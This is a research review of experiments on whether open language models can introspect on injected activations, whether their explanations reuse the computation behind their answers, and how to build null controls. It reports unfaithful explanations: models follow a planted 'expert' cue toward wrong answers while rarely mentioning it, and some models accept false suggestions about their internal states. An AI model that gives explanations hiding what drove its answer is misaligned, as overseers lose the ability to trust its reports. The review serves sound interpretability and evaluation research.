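*Introspection or confusion?*, an early replication on open models with up to 22 billion parameters, challenged the control that uses unrelated questions. It argued that injection adds noise, which makes a confident "no" less certain whatever the question. In its tests, stronger injection raised the "yes" logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) relative to the "no" logit, in the same pattern for the introspection question and for a question about whether 1 + 1 = 3.

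*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports that injection at the earliest layer of Llama-3.1-8B seemed to let the model detect the change with 97.3% accuracy. But the injection moved the model towards "yes" about as much on factual questions whose answer was "no" (3.22 logits) as on the detection question (3.19 logits). Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

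Counting "yes" answers can miss such a shift, because a model may lean so strongly towards "no" on a factual question that the same push doesn't change its answer. This also matters for the clearest positive result in a smaller open model, which Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the opening exchange and stopped the injection before asking about it, so it could affect the answer only through what the model had stored about the earlier text. The injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% with a plain prompt, and from 0.8% to 39.9% with a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states.

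They also asked four kinds of unrelated question.

| Question | Usual probability of "yes" | Largest shift after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly no: can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | About 0% | Under 0.2 points |
| Clearly yes: is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen? | About 100% | Under 0.2 points |
| A matter of taste: does pineapple belong on pizza? | About 50% | 8.0 points |
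| Often answered wrongly: do snakes have eyelids? | Unreliable | 25.8 points |

The factual questions with clear answers are weaker controls than they look. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 logits. If the probability of "yes" on a factual question starts at 0.001%, the same shift raises it only to 0.08%, which would look like no effect. The questions of taste are much more informative, because the same shift would take them from 50% to 99%. They moved by at most 8 points, so a uniform push towards "yes" cannot explain the result.

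A pull towards uncertainty is harder to rule out, because it would leave a question already at 50% unchanged. It would also move the questions that models often get wrong, and under several prompts these moved more than the introspection question. But the plain prompt is evidence against it. A shift of 4.4 logits would have raised 0.2% to about 14%, and the observed figure was only 0.3%, so any such pull would have to depend strongly on the prompt.

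The 39.9% result comes from one prompt and one model. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where chance is 50%. Qwen's best result, 84%, came from a prompt with meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient.

Researchers can control for a general shift toward answering "yes" by asking a question that isn't yes-or-no. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. At the best setting, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, although its yes-or-no reports had shown only a general shift. The ability disappeared when they injected the vector at later layers.

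*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a "none" option to a similar task with ten positions. Three open models averaged 44% to 66% accuracy on injected trials. When the researchers wrote the concept word at the position instead of injecting its vector, accuracy stayed low, so an out-of-place word does not explain the result. Random vectors of the same length gave accuracy below chance, but that comparison favours the concept vectors. The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors, then kept the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately. Applying the same selection to random vectors would give a fairer null.

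### Matching the damage, not just the length

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that random vectors of the same length are too weak a control even without such selection. A random direction usually disturbs the later computation less than a meaningful one, as in the GPT-2 experiments that compared isotropic and covariance-matched directions. A model might therefore report the meaningful vector only because it causes a larger disturbance. To control for this, Ferrara adjusts the random vector until it changes the model's output as much as the real intervention does. This null is more conservative but harder to build. Ferrara achieved the match in one model, overshot it in a second, and used vectors of a standard length in the other six.

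None of the eight open models, which had up to 15 billion parameters, could report whether their computation had been altered. An altered trial received a higher detection score than an unaltered one about 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half. Two positive controls showed that the information was available and that the test could detect a model that reported it. In the two models Ferrara studied most closely, a probe detected interventions from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such interventions classified all 200 test trials correctly. However, many of the interventions scaled or zeroed activations rather than adding a concept, so the result is weak evidence about concept injection in larger models.

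### When the input gives the answer away

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two requirements for evidence of introspection. One is privileged access, which means that nobody could produce the model's report from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which means that the model represents something about its own representations, such as the fact that one has been altered, and does not merely react to them.

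They first examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues from 2025, in which Llama models predicted labels derived from their own activations.

1. Collect first-person sentences, some of which describe wrongdoing, and train a probe to tell the two kinds apart from the model's activations.
2. Score new sentences along the probe's direction and divide the scores into two groups.
3. Show the model sentences with their group labels, then ask it to predict the label of another sentence.

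The labels come from activations, but they also largely follow whether a sentence describes wrongdoing. The model can learn this from the text, so success does not necessarily show self-knowledge.

To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues randomly permuted the wrongdoing labels before training the probe in step 1. The new probe still defines a real direction in the activations, and each sentence's activation still determines its label in step 3, but the labels are no longer linked to meaning. A model that could read its own activations could in principle predict these labels perfectly. Shuffling the labels in step 3 instead would also have removed their link to the activations, so even a model with perfect introspection could not have predicted them.

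With the permuted probe, accuracy fell close to the rate a model would achieve by always choosing the more common label. This is strong evidence that the original success came from meaning, but weaker evidence that the models have no access to their activations, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the prompts contained fewer than 500 examples. A repeat on a Qwen model with room for more examples gave the same result, which makes this concern less serious. Training a probe on the activations themselves with the same examples would still help show how much of the target is learnable.

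Ji-An and colleagues had also derived labels from the principal components of the activations. Singh and colleagues built an input-only baseline for these labels by training probes on the average of each sentence's token embeddings. The probes predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The models' accuracy is therefore no evidence that they used anything beyond the input, although this result does not prove that they used only the input.

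The same baseline undermined a study of whether models can predict how strongly they will favour a known fact over a false claim in the prompt. Probes given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 0.50 to 0.57 on a three-way choice, while the models scored 0.42 to 0.54. But the probes had 450 training sentences and the models had only 30 examples. The comparison shows that the names contain the information needed for the prediction, but not that a model could have learned to extract it from 30 examples.

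### Prompts that imitate an injection

Concept injection meets the first requirement by design, since the text is the same with and without the injection. But "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so accuracy cannot show which of them the model detects. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition. Without injecting anything, they opened the prompt with several sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every response. Four open models often classified these trials as injections. The table gives the results for three of the models they tested, when the only options were "injection" and "no injection".

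| Model | No intervention | Real injection | Prompt about the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma would have passed the usual test, where it made some correct reports and no false ones. But it reported an injection over four times as often when there was only a prompt as when there was a real injection. Qwen2.5-72B did not reproduce the detection effect, so its low rate in the last column is not a success.

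These results could reflect obedience to the prompt rather than sensitivity to anything unusual. The prompt required the model to mention the concept, and the instructions allowed it to name a concept only if it reported an injection. Reporting an injection was therefore the easiest way to comply. Lindsey's alternative prompt, which lets the model discuss a concept whether or not it reports an injection, would be a useful control.

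A version with three options partly removes this incentive, because the model can also name the concept after choosing "prompt manipulation". The models still failed to separate the two interventions reliably. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance, and Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With a different wording, Llama-3.1-70B chose "injection" on 40.2% of injected trials and 17.3% of prompt trials, which suggests some ability to tell them apart. But it chose "prompt manipulation" on 37.6% of injected trials, almost as often as it chose the correct answer.

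Lindsey tested a related distinction by injecting a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. The Claude models could often name the concept when asked about their "thoughts" and still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection did not simply replace the text. The test doesn't show that a model can tell an injected concept from one that the prompt made prominent, because the sentence and the concept were unrelated.

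Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too long, without representing anything about its own processing. They add that passing their three-way test would not prove second-order computation either. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change to one's internal state is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the change and does not directly translate it into words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that their model can report interventions, and leave open whether it could distinguish them from prompts.

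*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that in Gemma-3-27B, features soon after the injected layer respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise produce a "no". This mechanism is more than a bias towards answering "yes", but a detector of unusual states could work the same way.

The paper also traced where the ability comes from. Training the language model OLMo-3.1-32B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised its detection rate to 14.4 points above its false-alarm rate. After training on shuffled pairs, the difference was only 0.6 points, so extra training alone does not explain the ability.

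### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect that something has happened without detecting what. They tested 821 injected concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had detected the content of the injection, one would expect its wrong guesses to resemble the injected concept.

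They also found ways to change naming more than detection. Having the model write the concept word before the question raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. Stopping the injection before the model replied hardly affected detection. It sharply reduced mentions of the right concept for injections at middle or late layers, but made no significant difference to them at the earlier layers, where detection was highest.

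These results show that a model can succeed at detection but fail at naming. Detection may still carry some information about the concept, because a strong default answer such as "apple" could override a weak trace of it.

Their strictest controls test detection itself. At many layers, the model was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where it reported its own injections more often. Even there, at one setting, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for the real question was higher, but a sizeable part of it may come from a tendency to accept whatever an experimenter suggests.

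The main evidence that models can identify an injected concept comes from two experiments that try to rule out simple steering, in which the injected vector makes its own word more likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped the injection before the question, then asked for a number from a freshly shuffled list of nine concepts, so that a push towards the word "death" would not favour any particular number. Readings from a late layer identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the concept may persist in the stored activations without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their results support the objection, since identification was best under a prompt with which detection was at chance.

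Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, measured the effect of steering directly in six models that process both images and text. They injected concepts into Gemma-3-27B, which gave the exact concept word in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts and in 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. The injection alone therefore does not explain the naming. The other five models showed no such advantage. However, a single alternative question is a weak baseline, because a model's default word can depend heavily on the phrasing. Without any injection, the Qwen model that Lederman and Mahowald tested gave "apple" a probability of 97% after "Name a word", but 2.1% after "Name the first word that comes to mind".

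Gemma's reports of where the concept came from were also unreliable. In 22.7% of trials with a blank grey image, it reported the injected concept as something it saw. When the image showed an unrelated object, its rate of correctly reporting and naming an injected thought fell from 34.7% to 2.7%.

All these experiments treat the injected vector as the concept, but the vector also depends on the comparison words. It is

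v = a − m,

where a is the activation for the chosen word and m is the average for the comparison words. If the comparison words are all foods, the vector for "bread" loses most of what foods have in common, and a model that answers "food" will seem wrong for a reason the experimenter created. Lindsey compared each word with other random words, Singh and colleagues with the average of their own concept list, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues with a request to talk about anything. Their vectors for the same word are therefore not the same intervention.

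The choice of comparison list could also affect detection, because changing the list changes m and so adds the same amount to every concept vector before any rescaling. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a single direction partly distinguished the concepts that Gemma detected from those it missed. Giving detected concepts the missed concepts' values along that direction cut their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. A comparison list that moved every vector along this direction could therefore make a model look more or less introspective about all concepts. Rebuilding the vectors with several lists would show how much detection and naming each depend on the choice of list.

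## Does an explanation reuse the computation behind the answer? Scrambled-label nulls

People ask a model why it gave an answer more often than they ask whether someone has altered its activations. The model produces its explanation in a new computation that takes the question and its own answer as input. That computation may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may only produce a plausible reason for an answer of that kind. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models a reason that the experimenter controlled.

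Each multiple-choice question began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this cue made models choose X much more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

| Model | Rise in the rate of choosing X | Explanations that mention the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
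| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

These rates cannot settle the question, because an explanation could depend on the cue without naming it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models. The prompt gave X as the model's answer and continued with "Why did you choose (X)? Because". In a second version, the expert named a different wrong option, X′, but the answer stayed X. Any difference between the two explanations must come from the cue.

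However, after the swap the expert both names a different option and stops agreeing with the answer, so we cannot tell from the experiment which change matters.

### The effect minus the null's effect

Eftekharizadeh's rule is that the evidence for a claim is

effect of the real intervention − effect of the null intervention,

where the null goes through the same procedure at the same place but lacks the identity of the variable, in this case which option the expert named. Three common kinds of evidence each need a different null.

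| Evidence | Rival explanation | Null |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for any text | Other components of equal general importance |
| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with none |
| Editing a direction that encodes the cue changes the explanation | Any similar direction would do as well | A random direction with the covariance of real activations, and a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels |

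In a pilot with a more explicit cue, the search for components worked for the answer. It found 24 of 476 components that recovered 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same type from the same layers. For the explanation, this ratio was 2.42 at first but 1.85 on separate questions, below the required 2. The cue's effect on the explanation was also only 0.57 times its standard deviation, again below the required 2. This is mainly a failure of measurement, because the effect was too small to trace to particular components. The random components also weren't matched to the chosen ones in general importance, which the rule requires.

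The initial patches moved the explanation, but almost none of the effect depended on the cue. Activations from the answer moved the explanation by 0.194 when they came from a run with the original cue and by 0.189 when they came from a run with the other cue, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. The part common to both is their average, about 0.19, and the part that depends on the cue is half their difference, 0.0025. Eftekharizadeh traced the common part to misalignment, since the patches had put activations for words in the cue onto words in the question.

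After a neutral phrase of the same length fixed the alignment, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017 (95% interval −0.041 to 0.022). The paper says that a generic effect clearly remained, but the interval for that effect, −0.050 to 0.035, includes zero. A generic effect appeared when the expert recommended an option that did not exist (−0.053, interval −0.102 to −0.013), but there was again no sign that the cue's identity mattered. The patching test used 40 questions and one model, and its intervals are too wide for it to detect effects as small as those in the next experiment.

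### Editing the direction that encodes the cue

The main experiment looked for the cue in the activation at the last token before the answer.

1. For each question, record this activation when the expert names X and when the expert names X′. Subtracting one from the other removes whatever is specific to the question and leaves a difference d.
2. Give each option a vector b and fit these vectors by least squares, so that d ≈ b(X′) − b(X) across four-fifths of the questions.
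3. For each remaining question, take the direction b(X′) − b(X) and scale it to length 1.
4. Either erase the activation's component along this direction, or replace it with the value it has when the expert names X′.
5. Measure how far the probabilities for the first word of the explanation move towards those under the other cue. A score of 1 again means as far as changing the cue would move them.

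The fitted vectors predicted the differences in new questions very well, so information about the cue was present, but editing that information had almost no effect.

| Model | R² | Effect of erasing (95% interval) | Effect of replacing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.0000 (−0.0029 to 0.0030) | −0.0002 (−0.0007 to 0.0003) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.0028 (0.0022 to 0.0035) | 0.0000 (−0.0003 to 0.0003) |
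| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.0000 (−0.0001 to 0.0001) | 0.0001 (0.0000 to 0.0002) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.0006 (−0.0013 to 0.0001) | 0.0005 (0.0002 to 0.0008) |

The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the direction had 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This was well above the covariance-matched null. Eftekharizadeh drew the null directions with three random seeds, which gave scores of −0.0010, −0.0003 and −0.0007, and the interval for the difference excluded zero for each seed. Without another control, this would have looked like a small but reliable sign that the explanation uses the cue.

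For the other null, Eftekharizadeh randomly permuted the option labels separately for each training question, then fitted the vectors to the same differences. Erasing the resulting directions gave effects of 0.0018, 0.0022 and 0.0017, or 61% to 76% of the real direction's effect. The test required the 95% interval for this share to lie entirely below 50%, but its upper end reached as high as 100%. Singh and colleagues used permuted labels for a similar purpose in their introspection tests.

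### How scrambled labels can produce an effect

Scrambling the labels leaves the differences d unchanged, and every d is a real change in the activation caused by naming one option instead of another. The fit to scrambled labels therefore still returns a weighted sum of real cue differences, but with arbitrary weights.

The experiment had at most seven options, so the option vectors differ in at most six dimensions. An R² of 0.95 means that these dimensions contain about 95% of the squared length of the differences. They should also contain about 95% of a scrambled direction's squared length, because that direction is a sum of the same differences. For a direction spread evenly over the model's 3,072 dimensions, the figure would be 6/3,072, or about 0.2%. So although the scrambled direction no longer points from X to X′, it should still lie mostly in the dimensions where the model represents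 which option the expert named.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this kind of overlap for steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The real direction was the average difference between activations for pairs of contrasting examples. Each null direction was the same average, but with the sign of each difference reversed at random. Of 320 null directions in Qwen3-14B, 25.3% had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four, all with cosines above 0.8, had a larger effect than the real direction. This gave a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, which was too high to meet the threshold of 0.01.

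More examples would not remove the overlap. The standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = (typical length of a difference along the average direction) / (typical length of a difference),

where "typical" means the root mean square, and the number of examples cancels out. For Qwen3-14B the formula gives 0.61, and the observed value was 0.58. Luo and colleagues point out that overlap does not make the test invalid if the labels are exchangeable. It does narrow the meaning of a failure, because the real direction may have failed to beat directions that resemble it. They recommend reporting the cosines along with the p-value.

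Overlap affects erasure and steering differently. Adding a direction and adding its reverse push the model in opposite ways, so the effects of many scrambled directions tend to cancel. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared each of 109 steering interventions with 20 label-shuffled directions and 20 random directions of the same length. The real directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the label-shuffled ones averaged close to zero. But individual shuffled directions varied a lot, and the real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of its shuffled nulls in only 72.5% of cases, compared with about 96% for random directions.

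Erasing a direction and erasing its reverse are the same operation, so the effects of opposite scrambled directions don't cancel when averaged. Suppose only the real direction matters and a scrambled one has a cosine of c with it. Erasing the scrambled direction removes a share c of the relevant component, and only a share c of what it removes lies along the real direction, so it has c² of the effect of erasing the real direction. A cosine of 0.5 gives 25%. For random directions, c² averages 1/6, or 17%, in six dimensions and only 50% even in two.

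Overlap with the real direction is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 61% to 76%. Erasing other information about the named option probably also contributes. If the model no longer represents which option the expert named, the expert no longer clearly agrees with the answer. The other cue also removes that agreement, so the erasure would move the explanation the same way, even without the specific direction from X to X′.

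### What the remaining quarter to two-fifths can show

Subtracting the scrambled directions' effects from the real direction's effect leaves 0.0011, 0.0007 and 0.0011 for the three seeds. The interval excludes zero for the two seeds at 0.0011 but not for the one at 0.0007. This is some evidence that the real direction has a larger effect than the scrambled ones.

The evidence is weaker than the intervals suggest, because they come from resampling the questions while holding each scrambled fit fixed, which leaves out how much the effect varies between scrambles. With only three scrambles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25.

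The remainder also does not measure how much the explanation uses the cue. Removing a scrambled direction can also remove cue information, so subtracting its effect may subtract part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If the remainder is real, it could reflect either the option the expert named or the expert's agreement with the answer. The safest conclusion is that the covariance-matched null made the evidence look much more specific than it was.

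### Equal directions, unequal edits

Two directions of length 1 can produce edits of very different sizes. If an activation is (10, 1), erasing along the first axis removes 10 and erasing along the second removes 1. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the edits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real ones, so their size does not explain the failure. In Qwen3-8B, the null edits for erasure were 1.5 to 3.5 times as large as the real ones, so we can conclude little from the larger effects of those nulls.

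Edit size matters most for the one result that passed. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the component along the real direction had an effect of 0.00047. Scrambled directions produced 16% to 23% of that effect, and covariance-matched directions produced 1% to 4%, so the result met the criterion for all three seeds. But the real edit was nearly three times as large as the scrambled edits and about twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones.

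For changes this small, the effect should grow roughly in proportion to the edit. Scrambled edits enlarged to the size of the real one would then reproduce about 40% to 65% of its effect, so the result might well fail the 50% limit. The option named and the expert's agreement are also confounded here. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with both alternative explanations and leaves them unresolved.

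Other researchers have equalised the size of the edits in advance. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) rescales each edit until its actual size is within 0.1% of the target. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) accepts a random or shuffled control only if its computed length equals that of the real edit.

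Equalising the edits could bias the comparison against the real direction, though. Replacement changes the activation most along directions where the two cues differ, and the real direction was fitted to that difference. Some of the extra size of its edit is therefore expected if it carries the cue. Reporting the effect both as measured and per unit of edit would show whether the conclusion depends on equalising.

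### Why failure means only "not established"

To guard against searching for a favourable result, Eftekharizadeh assigned each question to a development, selection or test set by hashing its identifier. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the option vectors best predicted the differences in the development set, regardless of whether editing there had any effect, set the thresholds in advance, and analysed each model's test data once, with all three seeds together.

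Llama-3.2-1B shows why this helps. In the selection set, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. In the test set, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero. (The tests of components and patching never got as far as the test set.)

The rule for choosing the layer picked layer 2 or 3 in every model, probably because the named option is still close to its original form there. But the model may never use the cue from the edited position when it writes the explanation, because later tokens can attend directly to the expert's sentence, which the edit leaves untouched.

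Erasing one direction may not even remove the information at that place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, erased the direction a probe had found and then trained a new probe on what was left. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the erasure in one small model, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. Jiang then kept removing directions until linear probes failed. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task as a result, but less than 3% when the same number of random directions was removed. Some of the representations had looked irrelevant when only one direction was erased.

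This supports the asymmetry in Eftekharizadeh's rules. Beating the null is necessary but not sufficient for claiming that the explanation uses the cue. Failing to beat it means only that this intervention, at this place and on this measure, did not establish the claim. Supporting the opposite claim, that explanations do not use the cue, would require a test with known power. A useful check would be to measure how the same edit affects the answer, which the cue is known to influence. If the answer hardly changed either, the tiny effects on the explanation would be only weak evidence that explanations do not use the cue.

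One of the paper's safeguards is too loose to help. Every null passed it, but it only requires the null's effect to stay within ±0.10, a bound about 36 times the largest cue effect in the study. The explanations are no more informative, because the edits almost never changed their text. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 99% of the comparisons showed no change.

The study covers only one cue sentence and four models of up to about 8 billion parameters. A bias learned in training might also work differently from one placed in the prompt. When a model had resisted the cue, it had to explain an answer it had not chosen. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of those cases, compared with 3.1% when it had followed the cue, so the two kinds of explanation may also differ internally. The paper has a single author, and it would be useful for another group to replicate the study with more scrambles and larger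 models.

Evidence of shared computation is stronger in models trained to explain themselves. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a hint were removed, while keeping its answers close to those of the original model. They then patched activations at many layers and tokens and measured the effects on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model trained without the constraint on its answers. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had earlier used patching to compare the causes of answers and explanations.

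A high correlation shows that the same places matter for both the answer and the explanation, but some places matter for almost any output. This may partly account for the 0.527 in the comparison model, though it is harder to explain the gap between the two models that way. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, the missing null is a patch from a question that differs just as much but has the same answer and explanation. If such patches also moved both outputs together, the correlation would reflect the general importance of those places, not that the explanation reuses what determined the answer.

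## Building a null for a claim about hidden-state dynamics

Eftekharizadeh built nulls into the experiment, but a reader can also design them for a published claim. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, report that a language model's activations change more from one token to the next in correct reasoning traces than in incorrect ones. They interpret the size of these changes as a sign of reasoning inside the model.

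Their statistic, StALT, gives each trace one score:

StALT = average over tokens t of Σₗ w(t, l) × ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖.

Here h(t, l) is the activation at token t in layer l, and the double bars mean the length of the difference, so each term measures the size of a step. The weights w add up to 1 at each token and favour layers whose activations differ most from the layer below. In four of the five reasoning models, giving all the weight to the layer that differed most produced the same results to four decimal places. StALT is therefore in effect the average step size in one layer, though the layer may change from token to token.

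Furuya and Tanimura ran these five models, and two without reasoning training, five times on several sets of questions. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is chance). The table compares StALT with a baseline that scores traces only by how short they are.

| Model | StALT, competition mathematics | Shorter trace | StALT, graduate science | Shorter trace |
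|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (no reasoning training) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If the scores in both groups were bell-shaped and equally spread out, an AUROC of 0.74 would mean the group averages differed by about 0.9 standard deviations. Across five reasoning models and five sets of questions, length alone did better than StALT in 12 of 25 comparisons, worse in 9 and the same in 4.

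Furuya and Tanimura included some controls. When they grouped Qwen3-4B's mathematics traces by length, StALT still predicted correctness. Its effects were weaker in models without reasoning training and on subjects that depend more on knowledge. Turning on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised StALT on mathematics problems, as they had predicted. On the graduate science questions, StALT fell with thinking mode on, even though accuracy rose. They suggest that recalling facts diluted the reasoning in the longer traces.

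### A null for each rival explanation

| Rival explanation | Null | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem difficulty | Permute "correct" and "incorrect" among attempts at the same problem | Each problem's success rate and every score | The link between score and outcome within a problem |
| Trace length | Permute them only among attempts of similar length at the same problem | Also, roughly, the link between length and outcome | The link between score and outcome at a given length |
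| Token types | Run the same traces through the base model | The text and a general knowledge of language | The effects of reasoning training |
| Token types | Run the same traces through random weights | The text and the identity of each token | Everything the model learned |
| Activation size | Recompute each step from the real activation lengths and one average angle | The length of every activation, in order | Differences between traces in how sharply activations turn |

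Problem difficulty is the most serious rival explanation. Suppose a model gets four of five attempts right on an easy problem and one of five on a hard one. StALT is 12 for every attempt at the easy problem and 10 for every attempt at the hard one. Of the 25 pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, the correct one scores higher in 16, lower in 1 and the same in 8. With ties counting as half, the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80, even though StALT can't distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

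Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems),

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. In the example this is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80. Furuya and Tanimura averaged their results over five runs, and each run had one attempt per problem. Within a run, λ is therefore 0, and the AUROC compares only attempts at different problems.

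Permuting the labels within each problem would leave the AUROC in the example at 0.80 every time, so p = 1. The same test can be run on the real traces without generating new text, because each problem already has five attempts. Only problems with both successes and failures would count.

Bulut's results show how much problem difficulty can explain. For 192,315 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a predictor using only the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem reached an AUROC of 0.873. In a smaller model, a probe on activations from the first four tokens scored 0.849 across problems, but 0.496, about chance, within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

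StALT uses the whole trace, which may contain more information about the attempt. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on complete traces to predict errors. In four models, the probe's error scores were 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for wrong traces than for correct traces on the same problems. In a fifth model, trained for reasoning, the difference was reversed and not significant. Each comparison included only 13 to 24 problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

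Correcting for trace length can even reverse the sign of a result. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how directly activations travel from the start of a trace to its end by dividing the straight-line distance by the length of the path. For reasoning models on programming problems, directness had a median correlation of −0.73 with difficulty. After they removed the part of directness predicted by a regression on log length, the correlation was +0.41. But the result depends on the method of correction. Across models, the results from this method correlated at −0.62 with those from comparing traces in the same length group.

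StALT is an average, so unlike a sum, it does not automatically increase with trace length. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) summed the changes between successive 500-token segments and found that correct traces changed less in total. The two findings are compatible. If a correct trace has 10 steps of size 12 and an incorrect one has 20 steps of size 10, the correct trace has the larger average but the smaller total (120 against 200).

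Vilas and colleagues also used their signals to choose among several attempts at the same problem, and accuracy was 2.6% higher on average than with majority voting. Length could still explain that gain if wrong attempts tend to be longer, but difficulty cannot, because it is the same for every attempt at a problem.

Furuya and Tanimura's length groups control for length but mix problems of different difficulty. A good null has to hold both constant, which takes many more than five attempts per problem; Bulut's within-problem analysis used 256. Such a null may also be too strict, because if a bad approach makes a trace longer, matching on length removes part of a real effect.

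Correct and incorrect traces also differ in wording. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares them with the problem and the length held constant. On one task, incorrect traces contained more hedging. On another, they repeated more phrases and had a less varied vocabulary. Such differences could change the step size in any network that processes the text.

Running the same traces through the base model and a network with random weights tests whether the gap between correct and incorrect traces depends on reasoning training. Furuya and Tanimura compared Qwen3-4B with its base version, but each version wrote its own text, so differences between them could come from the text or the model. If the random network produces the same gap, token identity is enough to explain it. If only the base model does, the gap reflects something the model learned before its reasoning training.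 That could still include reasoning, since *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that a base model's activations already form separate regions for different reasoning steps. The networks' activations may differ greatly in scale, so the comparison should use AUROCs or standardised gaps.

Activation size matters because doubling every activation doubles the length of every step. For neighbouring activations of lengths a and b at an angle θ, the squared length of the step between them is a² + b² − 2ab cos θ. Computing this with the real lengths, but the same average cosine for every trace, shows how large a gap activation size alone would produce.

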